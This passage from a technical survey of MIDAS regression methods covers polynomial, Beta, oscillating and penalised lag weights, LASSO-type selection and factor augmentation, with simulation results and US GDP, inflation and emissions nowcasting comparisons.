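From about 2015, several econometricians tried to find lag weights that had few parameters, like exponential Almon and Beta weights, but were as simple to estimate as free weights, at least for regressions with one or a few predictors. One way was to return to Almon's polynomial.

### Almon's polynomial in a MIDAS regression

Almon's constructed regressors and OLS work unchanged when the predictor is published more often than the target. Wong and Tsay (2022), in *Mallows Model Averaging Estimator for the MIDAS Model with Almon Polynomial Weight*, credit this version of MIDAS to a 2011 paper by Chen and Tsay.

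Wong and Tsay tested how well the method works when the polynomial is not exactly right, using data generated with exponential Almon weights and a true total effect of 3. When the weights declined fast, a cubic over 14 lags gave an average estimate of 3.02. When they declined slowly, the average estimate was 2.70, because about 12% of the true weight lay beyond those 14 lags. In the slow case, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 observations reduced the root mean squared error only from 0.36 to 0.31.

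A window of 34 lags solved this problem, but with the fast decline the cubic now gave 2.92, because it cannot fall to zero within about ten lags and then stay there for the rest of the window. A quartic brought the estimate back to 3.02. Anyone using the polynomial in MIDAS therefore faces the same choice of degree and lag length that troubled researchers in the 1970s.

### Averaging by the Mallows criterion

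Wong and Tsay also dealt with uncertainty about which predictors to include. They estimate one regression with the first predictor, one with the first two, and so on, using the same polynomial degree throughout. They then average the fitted values $\hat y_q$ with non-negative weights $\omega_q$ that sum to one and minimise the Mallows criterion:

$$C(\omega) = \Bigl\lVert y - \sum_q \omega_q \hat y_q \Bigr\rVert^2 + 2\hat\sigma^2 \sum_q \omega_q k_q$$

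Here $k_q$ is the number of coefficients in regression $q$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ comes from the largest regression. The factor of 2 is there because an unnecessary coefficient fits noise, which lowers the sum of squared residuals by $\sigma^2$ on average, and also adds $\sigma^2$ of estimation error to the fitted values. Wong and Tsay prove that, in large samples and under certain conditions, these weights do as well as the best possible ones.

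In their simulations, the target depended on 12 predictors, of which the forecaster had six. The table gives the mean squared error in estimating the predictable part of the target, with 34 lags of each predictor. The unpredictable part has a variance of 4.

| True weights | Observations | Free weights | Averaged, cubic | Averaged, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 300 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
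| Slow decline | 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fast decline | 300 | 2.96 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| Fast decline | 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 0.92 |

The improvement over free weights comes from the polynomial, not from averaging. Free weights on six predictors take 205 coefficients, which with 300 observations should give an estimation error of 4 × 205/300 = 2.73. The cubic has 25, which should give an error of 0.33. With the signal from the six missing predictors added, the largest cubic regression on its own should have a score of about 0.61 in the first row, close to the 0.62 for the average.

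The choice between a cubic and a quartic mattered much more in the fast-decline rows. With 1,000 observations, the cubic did worse than free weights. Wong and Tsay could also have used the Mallows criterion to average polynomials of different degrees, which might have been more useful here, but they kept the degree fixed.

### One OLS regression for each Beta curve

Ghysels and Qian (2019), in *Estimating MIDAS regressions via OLS with polynomial parameter profiling*, kept the Beta curve and changed how to estimate it. Because OLS gives the best slope and intercept for any given $\theta$, the forecaster can run one regression for each $\theta$ on a grid and keep the one that fits best, which is called profiling. If $X(\theta)$ contains a constant, any lags of the target and the weighted average of the predictor, the estimate is

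$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; y'X(\theta)\bigl[X(\theta)'X(\theta)\bigr]^{-1}X(\theta)'y$$

The expression on the right is the sum of squares that the regression explains, so maximising it minimises the squared residuals.

Ghysels and Qian consider Beta weights especially suitable. With $\theta_1$ fixed at 1, only $\theta_2$ needs to be searched. For 60 daily lags, $\theta_2 = 30$ already puts 64% of the weight on the latest two days. Trying every value from 1 to 30 in steps of 0.1 takes 291 regressions, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The forecaster needs no starting values, and the estimates match those of a successful nonlinear search to within the grid spacing.

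With several predictors, the grid becomes too large. Two predictors with 291 values each require about 85,000 regressions, and four require 7 billion. The R package midasr offers the Golub-Pereyra algorithm, which also separates the linear parameters from the others but searches for $\theta$ instead of trying every value.

Profiling does not remove the statistical problems of the Beta lag. The weights still share one sign, and the ordinary t test of the slope is still invalid. The OLS standard errors from the best regression are also generally too small, because they are computed as if $\theta$ were known.

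#### Errors in the published data

*Estimation of MIDAS Regressions with Errors-in-the-Variables* proves that profiling becomes inconsistent when the published figures contain measurement errors. An example with three free weights shows why. Suppose the target depends only on the true value of an indicator in the latest month, with a coefficient of 1, and neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. The published figures contain independent errors whose variance is a fifth of the indicator's. Even in a very large sample, OLS then gives weights of 0.59, 0.23 and 0.10, because the two earlier months help to estimate the latest month's true value.

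The proposed correction subtracts the expected contribution of the errors from $X(\theta)'X(\theta)$ before inverting it. In simulations with nine monthly lags and an error variance of 0.5 in both series, the corrected estimator's bias in the regression coefficients fell from 0.17 with 24 quarters of data to 0.015 with 120, while the uncorrected estimator's bias levelled off above zero. But to use the correction, the researcher has to know the variances of the measurement errors.

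A forecaster usually shouldn't make this correction. In the three-month example, applying the true weights of 1, 0 and 0 to the published figures leaves 20% of the signal's variance unexplained, while the biased OLS weights leave only 12%. The correction is useful for learning the true timing of an effect. A more relevant problem for nowcasting is that estimating the weights on revised data may give too much weight to the latest month, whose first published figure is less accurate.

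### Penalising rough weights in daily data

In 2015, Jörg Breitung and Christoph Roling applied Shiller's smoothness penalty to MIDAS and used it to forecast inflation. They called their method nonparametric because the weights need not follow any particular formula. It can work even with more lags than observations.

The main difficulty is choosing the strength of the penalty, $\kappa$. A penalised regression with 60 lags has 60 coefficients, but they cannot all move freely. The usual measure of how many parameters it effectively uses is

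$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl[X(X'X + \kappa^2R'R)^{-1}X'\bigr]$$

With a penalty on second differences and enough observations, the effective number of parameters falls from 60 towards 2, the number needed to define a straight line, as $\kappa$ grows from zero. A criterion such as AIC can then balance fit against this number.

Breitung and Roling's method requires the researcher to choose how much to smooth the lag weights instead of which curve to fit. Dark and Harris (2024) describe the full procedure in *The underdamped oscillation MIDAS model*. The researcher starts with the longest window, finds the $\kappa$ that minimises a modified AIC, then shortens the window and repeats. The final choice is the window with the highest adjusted $R^2$. Breitung and Roling acknowledged that the modified AIC has limitations and that the method takes some experimentation.

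### The weighting schemes side by side

Dark and Harris, whose University of Melbourne working paper dates from 2021, proposed a curve that can rise above and fall below zero while dying out:

$$w_j = e^{-\gamma j/2}\bigl[A\cos(\alpha j) + B\sin(\alpha j)\bigr]$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast the weights decay, $\alpha$ sets how often they oscillate, and $A$ and $B$ set their size. If $\alpha$ is zero, the weights decline geometrically. Dark and Harris estimate the curve by NLS, but profiling should also work, because $A$ and $B$ enter linearly once $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fixed.

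They compared it with other schemes in simulations where the true weights followed an exponential Almon curve. Each sample had 100 observations of the target and 40 predictor values per period, uncorrelated from one day to the next. The table gives the mean squared forecast error divided by the variance of the unpredictable error, so a perfect forecasting method would score 1.

| True curve | Signal | Exponential Almon | Oscillating | Smoothness penalty | Almon polynomial |
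|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | weak | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Slow decline | strong | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Fast decline | weak | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Fast decline | strong | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Hump | weak | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Hump | strong | 1.04 | 2.29 | 1.16 | 3.35 |
| Nearly flat | weak | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Nearly flat | strong | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

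For declining and flat weights, Almon's polynomial is usually 2% to 6% less accurate than the right formula. The 1.64 for the exponential Almon curve is strange, because that curve is the correct one in that row and a stronger signal should make its shape easier to estimate. Dark and Harris don't explain it, but the numerical search probably failed in some samples. If so, even a forecaster who knew the right formula would have done better with a wrong one estimated by OLS.

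The polynomial did very badly on the hump, probably in part because of how Dark and Harris chose its window. Their final step used an AIC that penalized every lag, although a longer window adds no parameters to a polynomial. With 100 observations, this AIC favors a window 20 lags shorter unless the residual variance rises by more than 49%, so it may have cut off part of the hump.

#### Forecasts of inflation and industrial production

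Dark and Harris then made real one-month-ahead forecasts. They predicted the monthly change in US inflation from daily commodity prices for 1997 to 2018, and growth in US industrial production from the VIX, a measure of expected share-price volatility, for 2012 to 2021. The results are MSE ratios relative to a regression of the target on its own last two values. "AR terms" are those two values when added to the MIDAS regression.

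| Weights | Inflation, AR terms | Inflation, no AR terms | Production, AR terms | Production, no AR terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Almon | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Beta | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Almon polynomial | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Oscillating | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

Exponential Almon and Beta weights again performed almost identically. Almon's polynomial did better than both in three of the four columns and better than Beta in the fourth.

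The inflation results are more reliable than those for industrial production. Dark and Harris used a procedure that keeps every model whose errors are not clearly worse than the best model's. For squared errors in inflation, it kept only two versions of the oscillating curve and the polynomial with AR terms, whereas it kept all the models for industrial production. The thirteen months from May 2020 account for about two thirds of the squared error of the most accurate model for industrial production, so those results mostly reflect the pandemic.

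The comparison leaves out free weights. OLS could not have estimated them for industrial production, because there were 250 daily lags and only 240 months of data. Ghysels and colleagues compare free weights with Beta weights in the midasr documentation, using nine monthly lags of employment growth to forecast US GDP growth. For the nine quarters to mid-2011, the root mean squared error was 0.54 with ordinary Beta weights, 0.48 with a Beta curve whose last weight can differ from zero, and 0.45 with free weights. Nine quarters after one deep recession are too few to rank the methods, but the estimated weights suggest why the ordinary Beta curve had the largest error.

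### When a sign change is real

The free employment weights start at 2.00 for the latest month and end at −1.19 for the oldest. The more flexible Beta curve adds a constant to all the weights before rescaling them. The estimated constant was negative, and the resulting weights decline from about 2.1 to −1.2, close to the free ones. The ordinary Beta curve could not produce such weights. In the recovery after 2009, negative weights on old, very weak employment figures would have raised the forecasts, which helped then but might not in a normal year.

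The inflation data are a better reason to expect negative weights. In Dark and Harris's fit for June 2008, the oscillating weights are positive for about 30 trading days and negative afterwards. The positive weights sum to about 0.4, and the negative ones nearly cancel them. The exponential Almon fit has a slope of 0.44, so it captures the initial rise but not the reversal.

Dark and Harris interpret this as overshooting, in which commodity prices react too strongly at first. They note that in a 14-equation economic model of the UK, only inflation and exchange rates behave this way. A simpler possible explanation is that their target is the change in inflation. If higher commodity prices raise inflation for a month or two and inflation then returns to normal, its change is first positive and then negative, so the weights must sum to roughly zero. Forecasters can often predict such a sign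 change from how the variables are constructed.

Forcing one sign on such data can mislead about the direction of the effect. In the industrial production data, higher volatility seems to reduce output at first and raise it during the recovery. In the 13 estimates that used pandemic data, the Beta slope was always negative, while the exponential Almon slope was positive in nine. Each curve could describe only one of the two phases. The exponential Almon fit for September 2020 puts 93% of its weight on five days about ten weeks earlier, which looks more like a response to one episode than a stable relationship.

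Information criteria can help separate real sign changes from noise. Dark and Harris prove that, in a large enough sample, BIC (which they call the Schwarz criterion) correctly selects among oscillating weights, geometric weights and no effect. For the inflation data, BIC implied odds in favour of oscillation of only about 2 to 1 in April 2003, but over 100,000 to 1 by June 2008. These odds depend on the model's assumptions and on the window of data.

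The true curve is harder to identify in small samples with weak signals. In two simulated cases with 100 observations, BIC selected the true oscillating curve in only 6% and 3% of samples. Yet choosing by BIC gave slightly better forecasts than always fitting the true curve. A sign change that is too weak to detect may therefore not be worth modelling, even if it is real.

### Testing a weighting function

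A more general check is to compare the restricted weights with free ones. The test in midasr estimates both regressions and calculates

$$(\hat\beta - \tilde\beta)'A(\hat\beta - \tilde\beta)$$

where $\hat\beta$ contains the free OLS coefficients, $\tilde\beta$ contains those implied by the curve, and $A$ scales the differences by their sampling variability. If the curve is right, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient that the curve saves. A second version allows for errors that are correlated over time or have changing variance. Ghysels and colleagues recommend the simpler one if there is no sign of either, because it is more accurate in small samples.

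They try the test on the simulated data they used to demonstrate the search algorithms, where both predictors have exponential Almon weights. The unrestricted regression has 27 coefficients and the correct restricted one has seven, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. The statistic is 16.6, with a p-value of 0.68. They then replace one predictor's hump-shaped weights with a geometric curve over a shorter window. The statistic rises to 36.9 with 17 degrees of freedom, and the p-value falls to 0.003.

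The test checks whether the true lag weights lie on the curve, not which weights forecast better. In the earlier example of a quadratic over 12 lags with 100 quarters of data, the curve and the free weights forecast equally well if the curve misses signal worth 10% of the error variance. With exactly that much missing, the test would still reject the curve at the 5% level in roughly 57% of samples. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that free weights would forecast better.

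An example with stock-market volatility shows the same thing. Ghysels and colleagues fitted step weights for the latest day, week and month to about 3,400 days of S&P 500 data. When compared with free weights, the steps were rejected by the test (p = 0.04), but an exponential Almon curve was not (p = 0.31). The steps still forecast better than the free weights over 100 days, with a mean squared error of 10.5 against 10.8. A version of the curve with fewer lags had an error of 10.3.

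The test requires estimating the unrestricted regression, so it cannot be used where a restriction matters most, such as in a quarterly regression with 132 daily lags. In such cases, a forecaster can only compare curves with one another, by an information criterion or by how accurately they forecast in the past.

### A worked example: carbon emissions in US states

Official figures for state energy use appear about 18 months after the year ends, and those for carbon emissions take about nine months longer. *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* therefore nowcasts annual growth in energy use per person and then uses a bridge equation to nowcast emissions. The predictors are 52 weekly values of an economic conditions index, 12 monthly values of electricity sales and four quarterly values of personal income.

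With one lag of the target and no restrictions on the weights, the regression would have 69 coefficients plus an intercept for each state. The study restricts only the weekly weights, which follow a cubic whose value and slope are both zero at the last lag, 51 weeks before the latest figure. This cuts the 69 coefficients to 19, and least squares can estimate the whole equation at once. In the simplest curve of this kind, the weight at lag $c$ is proportional to $(51-c)^2$, so the index from 26 weeks before the latest one gets 24% of the latest one's weight.

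The nowcasts cover 2009 to 2018 and are updated weekly. The ratio of their root mean squared error to that of a forecast that always equals past average growth was 0.97 in the sixth week of the year, 0.72 in the 24th and 0.64 in the 48th. Electricity sales alone produced most of this improvement, with a ratio of about 0.65 at best. At the end of the year, the full model was still less accurate than the historical average in at least a tenth of the states.

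The pandemic changed which predictors were useful. For 2019 to 2021, adding personal income made the nowcasts much worse than the historical average, perhaps because government payments raised incomes while activity fell. Models that included the weekly index but not income had the smallest errors.

These results support using weekly data, but they don't show that the restricted cubic is the best way to weight it, because the study tested no other weekly weights. The end-point restriction is questionable here. If the index measures growth over the previous 12 months, annual growth should depend about equally on all 52 weeks once the year is over, but the cubic gives the earliest weeks almost no weight.

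Even free weekly weights would have been feasible. With 50 states and nearly two decades of data, the first regression had about 900 rows. By the formula $K/(T-K-1)$, 69 coefficients would add about 8% to the error variance, compared with 2% for 19. The true increase would be larger because states share national booms and recessions, so their rows are not independent. Someone nowcasting a single national series has far fewer rows and therefore more reason to restrict the weights.

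## From 2019: polynomial lags with many predictors

Forecasters usually have dozens of indicators, and a lag curve reduces only the number of parameters per indicator. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, give the example of 35 monthly series with a year of lags each. Estimating every lag weight freely would require 35 × 12 = 420 coefficients, but the US has fewer than 300 quarters of GDP growth since the Second World War. Cubic Almon lags reduce the number to 140. By the formula $K/(T-K-1)$, estimating 140 coefficients from 300 quarters would still add 88% to the error variance. With 60 quarters, OLS would have no unique solution.

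Pooling separate nowcasts avoids this problem. Penalised regression instead puts all the predictors in one equation and shrinks their coefficients, many of them to exactly zero.

Exponential Almon and Beta weights are awkward in such an equation. Each predictor adds two shape parameters to the numerical search, and those of irrelevant predictors are unidentified. With 100 candidates, most are probably irrelevant. Weights that are linear in their parameters avoid both difficulties. If $Z_n$ contains Almon's constructed regressors for predictor $n$, the equation is

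$$y = \alpha + \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\theta_n + \varepsilon$$

and dropping predictor $n$ means setting the few numbers in $\theta_n$ to zero. The sum of squares is still quadratic in the parameters. With a convex penalty, the whole problem is convex, so a search cannot stop at a false minimum.

### Penalties on coefficients and on groups

The best-known penalty is the LASSO, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It minimises

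$$\frac1T\Bigl\lVert y-\alpha-\sum_n Z_n\theta_n\Bigr\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_n\lVert\theta_n\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\theta_n\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the regressors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the LASSO moves every OLS coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$. Coefficients smaller than $\lambda$ become exactly zero.

Lags of one series are strongly correlated. The first version of *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions*, which Matteo Mogliani wrote alone in 2019, points out that the LASSO tends to pick one of several similar lags more or less at random and discard the others. The LASSO also cannot select more regressors than there are observations.

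The group LASSO replaces $\lVert\theta_n\rVert_1$ with $\lVert\theta_n\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. Each predictor's polynomial forms one group. With uncorrelated regressors, the solution is

$$\theta_n = \max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\lVert\hat\theta_n\rVert_2}\Bigr)\hat\theta_n$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ contains the OLS coefficients. The penalty scales the whole curve down without changing its shape, or removes it. The sparse-group LASSO mixes the two penalties,

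$$\phi\,\lVert\theta_n\rVert_1 + (1-\phi)\,\lVert\theta_n\rVert_2$$

with $\phi$ between 0 and 1. It can drop a predictor, and it can also simplify the curve of a predictor that stays.

Suppose that two predictors have three polynomial terms each and that $\lambda$ is 0.1:

| Method | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 |
| LASSO | 0.20, 0.02, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
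| Group LASSO | 0.21, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, $\phi=0.5$ | 0.20, 0.06, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The group LASSO keeps the second predictor because it penalizes the three coefficients together, and their combined size of 0.12 is large enough. The LASSO penalizes each coefficient separately, and each is too small to keep.

### Why the choice of polynomials now matters

OLS gives the same lag weights whether the polynomial is written in raw powers, Lagrange's form or orthogonal polynomials. Adding a penalty changes this, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients, which depends on how the polynomial is written.

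Let $u$ be a lag's position in the window, from 0 for the latest to 1 for the oldest. The first three Legendre polynomials on this interval, $1$, $2u-1$ and $6u^2-6u+1$, are orthogonal. Another option is the Bernstein polynomials, $(1-u)^2$, $2u(1-u)$ and $u^2$, which are never negative and sum to one. The table gives the coefficients that produce three simple weight curves.

| Weight curve | Raw powers | Legendre | Bernstein |
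|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $1$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Declining, $(1-u)^2$ | 1, −2, 1 | 1/3, −1/2, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rising, $u^2$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0, 0, 1 |

The declining and rising curves are mirror images, but with raw powers the LASSO penalty on the declining curve is four times as large, so the method would favour weight on the oldest data for no good reason. Rescaling the regressors to the same variance doesn't remove this asymmetry. With Legendre polynomials, both curves have the same penalty, and a strong LASSO penalty tends to leave only the constant, which is the traditional equal-weighted average. With Bernstein polynomials, the LASSO favours weights concentrated at one end of the window, and a flat curve needs all three terms.

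The group LASSO is less sensitive to the choice of polynomials. If they are orthogonal and scaled to unit length, $\lVert\theta_n\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the weight curve, so any other set of the same degree that meets these conditions gives the same estimate.

Simulations by Babii and colleagues show that the basis can matter even when it barely reduces the number of parameters. The target depended on three monthly predictors with 12 lags each, and the forecaster also had seven irrelevant ones. Legendre polynomials up to degree 10 take 11 coefficients per predictor, compared with 12 free weights. With 50 observations, the LASSO forecast much better with the polynomials than with free weights, and the sparse-group LASSO did even better. The polynomials help because the penalty sets small coefficients to zero, and a smooth curve needs many small lag weights but only a few large Legendre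 coefficients.

However, the design favoured this method because the true weights followed Beta densities with parameters (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 2), which are all polynomials of degree two or three. The (2, 2) density, for example, is exactly the first Legendre polynomial minus the third.

### A Bayesian group LASSO with Almon lags

The later version of *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions*, by Mogliani and Anna Simoni, uses a cubic Almon lag for each predictor. Its value and slope are both zero at the last lag, which leaves two parameters per predictor. The group penalty enters as a prior distribution:

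$$\theta_n = 0 \text{ with probability } \pi_0, \qquad \text{otherwise}\quad p(\theta_n)\propto\exp\bigl(-\lambda_n\lVert\theta_n\rVert_2/\sigma\bigr)$$

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The spike at zero puts some of the probability on models that leave the predictor out. Without it, the most probable coefficients for given $\lambda_n$ and $\sigma$ are group LASSO estimates.

A computer draws from the resulting distribution one predictor at a time. It either sets $\theta_n$ to zero or draws new values for it, given the current coefficients of the other predictors. The forecast is the average over the draws retained from hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it averages over many combinations of predictors, as pooling averages over many single-predictor models.

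Each predictor has its own penalty, which the program adjusts as it goes. In round $s$, it changes $\log\lambda_n$ by

$$s^{-0.8}\bigl[(r+1)-\lambda_n^2\tau_n^2\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters in the group, here two, and $\tau_n^2$ is the current draw of the coefficients' prior variance relative to $\sigma^2$. When the coefficients are small, $\tau_n^2$ tends to be small too, the bracket is positive and the penalty rises. The steps shrink over time, so $\lambda_n$ settles down. In a test with four predictors, this took less than two minutes, compared with 30 for an older method that reruns the whole sampler for every update.

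#### Selection fails before the forecast does

Mogliani and Simoni simulated 200 quarters with 50 monthly predictors, of which five mattered. The next table shows how many of the five the method selected, and its root mean squared forecast errors relative to a model given the correct five. The correlation in the table is between the shocks to neighbouring predictors.

| True weights | Correlation | Relevant predictors found | Error, spike-and-slab | Error, ordinary LASSO |
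|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decline | 0.5 | 94% | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| Fast decline | 0.95 | 35% | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Slow decline | 0.5 | 98% | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Slow decline | 0.95 | 45% | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Nearly flat | 0.5 | 81% | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Nearly flat | 0.95 | 30% | 1.16 | 1.30 |

When the correlation rises to 0.95, the method misses more than half of the relevant predictors, yet its relative forecast error hardly changes, because similar predictors can replace one another, just as neighbouring lags can. So even if the nowcasts are good, a list of selected indicators is weak evidence about what drives GDP.

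The end-point restrictions helped when they were roughly true. At a correlation of 0.5, they raised the share of relevant predictors found by 15 percentage points when the weights declined quickly and by 11 points when they declined slowly. With nearly flat weights, they lowered it by 11 points. The advantage over other penalties also varied. With slowly declining weights and a correlation of 0.5, two other penalties, which shrink large coefficients less than the LASSO does, forecast equally well.

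#### US growth with 134 predictors

The GDP application used 125 monthly series and nine weekly or daily ones, each with a year of lags. Forecasts covered the 72 quarters from 2000 to 2017, and the first estimation sample had only 80 quarters. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a forecast that repeats the latest known growth rate; squaring them gives MSE ratios. Targeted factors are common movements among predictors chosen in an earlier selection step.

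| Method | Full quarter known | One month missing | Two months missing | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab group LASSO | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Targeted factors | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GDP's own past | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

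The group LASSO was the best or joint best method for nowcasts and one-quarter-ahead forecasts. At longer horizons it was less accurate than targeted factors, and four quarters ahead even a regression on past GDP growth did better. Small differences should not be taken too seriously, because the group LASSO's nowcast was less accurate with the full quarter's data than with a month missing, which is hard to explain except by chance.

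The method relied mainly on one predictor, the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index of business conditions, and selected virtually no financial series for nowcasting. This partly reflects the prior. Mogliani and Simoni's settings for $\pi_0$ imply that, before any data are considered, the expected number of selected predictors is about one out of 134.

The ADS index also creates a timing problem because GDP is one of the series it summarises. Mogliani and Simoni used the latest editions of all data, not the figures a forecaster would have had at the time. The index values for a past quarter may therefore already reflect that quarter's GDP, which would make the nowcasts look better than they could have been. A regression on the ADS index alone would show how much the other 133 predictors add.

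### Legendre polynomials and the New York Fed's data

Babii and colleagues ran a stricter test, nowcasting the first published GDP figure using data as they stood on each date. They compared their nowcasts with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which used a dynamic factor model, a state-space model with a few hidden factors.

The coefficients on 12 monthly lags of each of 34 macroeconomic series followed a cubic, written in Legendre polynomials. This left 136 coefficients to estimate, and each regression used only the latest 60 quarters. A second version added eight financial series and 76 series that measure how much *Wall Street Journal* articles covered particular topics. The news series had three monthly lags and a quadratic, which doesn't restrict the lag coefficients because it has three coefficients of its own, so the polynomial only changes what the penalty acts on.

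Babii and colleagues chose the method's two tuning parameters, $\lambda$ and $\phi$, by cross-validation. They divided the sample into five blocks of consecutive quarters and tested each pair of values on every block after estimating on the other four. Blocks suit time series better than random subsets, which would place each test quarter between two closely related quarters in the estimation sample.

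Their theory explains how a regression with more coefficients than observations can forecast at all. If $s$ measures how many coefficients matter and $p$ is the total number, the squared error from estimation is of order

$$\frac{s\log p}{T}$$

when the data have light tails. Having to search among 136 coefficients thus costs a factor of about 5, the logarithm of 136, and not a factor of 136. Heavy tails and strong persistence add a second term that rises with a power of $p$. Macroeconomic data have both features, so adding series isn't as cheap as the logarithm suggests.

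The next table gives root mean squared errors for 2002 to mid-2017, relative to a regression of GDP growth on its previous value.

| Method | Two months before quarter end | One month before | At quarter end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, 34 series | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, 118 series | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LASSO with free lag weights, 118 series | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
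| Ridge with free lag weights, 118 series | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Median professional forecaster | not available | 0.64 | not available |

With the same 34 series, the sparse-group LASSO nowcast was clearly more accurate than the New York Fed's two months before the end of the quarter. A month later its advantage was too small to rule out chance, and by the end of the quarter it was close to zero. Across the three dates together, the improvement was significant at the 5% level.

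Financial and news data improved the nowcast made one month before the end of the quarter but made the earliest nowcast worse. They helped most during the financial crisis. Even with 118 series, the model did not beat the median forecast from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters, although the difference was not significant.

One month before the end of the quarter, the sparse-group LASSO's mean squared error was 59% lower than that of the LASSO with free lag weights. The two methods differ in both the polynomials and the grouping, and the GDP exercise does not include a LASSO with polynomials but no groups, so it is unclear which change helped more.

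### Adding common factors

A penalty that drops most predictors suits a target that depends on a few of them. If GDP instead follows a broad movement shared by all the series, a factor describes it better. Researchers usually estimate factors with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the predictors that explain the most variance in them.

Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, allow for both. They first multiply the lags of every series by Legendre polynomials up to degree three. They then extract factors from the constructed macroeconomic regressors and estimate

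$$\min_{\delta,\gamma}\;\lVert y-W\delta-\hat F\gamma\rVert^2+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta)$$

where $W$ contains past GDP growth and all the constructed regressors, $\hat F$ contains the factors and $\Omega$ is the sparse-group penalty. The factors carry no penalty.

In simulations where the target depended on both a factor and a few individual series, the combined method naturally did best. With 100 observations and Gaussian errors, its MSE was 0.90, compared with 1.20 for the sparse-group LASSO and 1.50 for factors alone.

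Beyhum and Striaukas used 76 monthly macroeconomic series and 36 weekly financial series to nowcast US GDP growth. The errors below are root mean squared errors relative to those of a regression of GDP growth on its last four values.

| Method | Two months before quarter end | One month before | At quarter end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2008 to mid-2022* | | | |
| Factors only | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sparse-group LASSO | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
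| Both | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| *2008 to 2019* | | | |
| Factors only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Sparse-group LASSO | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Before the pandemic, adding factors made almost no difference. With the pandemic included, it more than halved the error at the end of the quarter. The published ratios imply that, over the ten quarters from the start of 2020, the root mean squared error was about 12.5 percentage points for the sparse-group LASSO and 4.8 for the combined method. Most of this comes from the second and third quarters of 2020, when GDP collapsed and rebounded, so the case for adding factors depends largely on two observations.

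Beyhum and Striaukas conclude that recessions result from a mixture of common shocks and shocks to particular series. The LASSO penalty may be a simpler explanation for their results. Shrinking a coefficient by a fifth does little harm in a normal quarter, but when the predictors imply a fall of 30%, it leaves the nowcast six points too high. The sparse-group LASSO did understate both the fall and the rebound. The factors are not penalized, so their coefficients are not shrunk in this way. Refitting the selected predictors by OLS would help distinguish the two explanations.

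Ready-made indices did about as well as estimated factors. Before the pandemic, replacing the factors with the ADS index gave ratios of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, better than the combined method on all three dates. Over the full period, the Chicago Fed's activity index had a ratio of 0.33 two months before the end of the quarter, compared with 0.58 for the estimated factors. The estimated factors were more accurate than either index on the two later dates.

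The combined method also did best at identifying recessions, though the period contains only two. At the end of the quarter, it gave a recession quarter a higher recession probability than a normal quarter in 98% of pairs, compared with 96% for the sparse-group LASSO and 74% for factors alone.

#### When a factor is weak

The theory behind the combined method assumes strong factors, which affect a substantial share of the predictors. Principal components are computed without using the target, so they can miss a factor that matters for GDP but affects few series. Suppose there are 100 predictors, 100 quarters and independent noise with variance 1. A factor with variance 1 and loadings of 0.3 then has to affect about 12 predictors before the leading component begins to reflect it. If the factor affects fewer predictors, the leading component is mostly noise.

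One remedy is to use the target to choose the series before extracting factors, as Mogliani and Simoni did for the targeted factors in their comparison. This selection step can overfit, but here it lowered the error ratio from 0.73 to 0.61 with one month missing, and from 0.91 to 0.73 four quarters ahead.

### Steps chosen from a calendar tree

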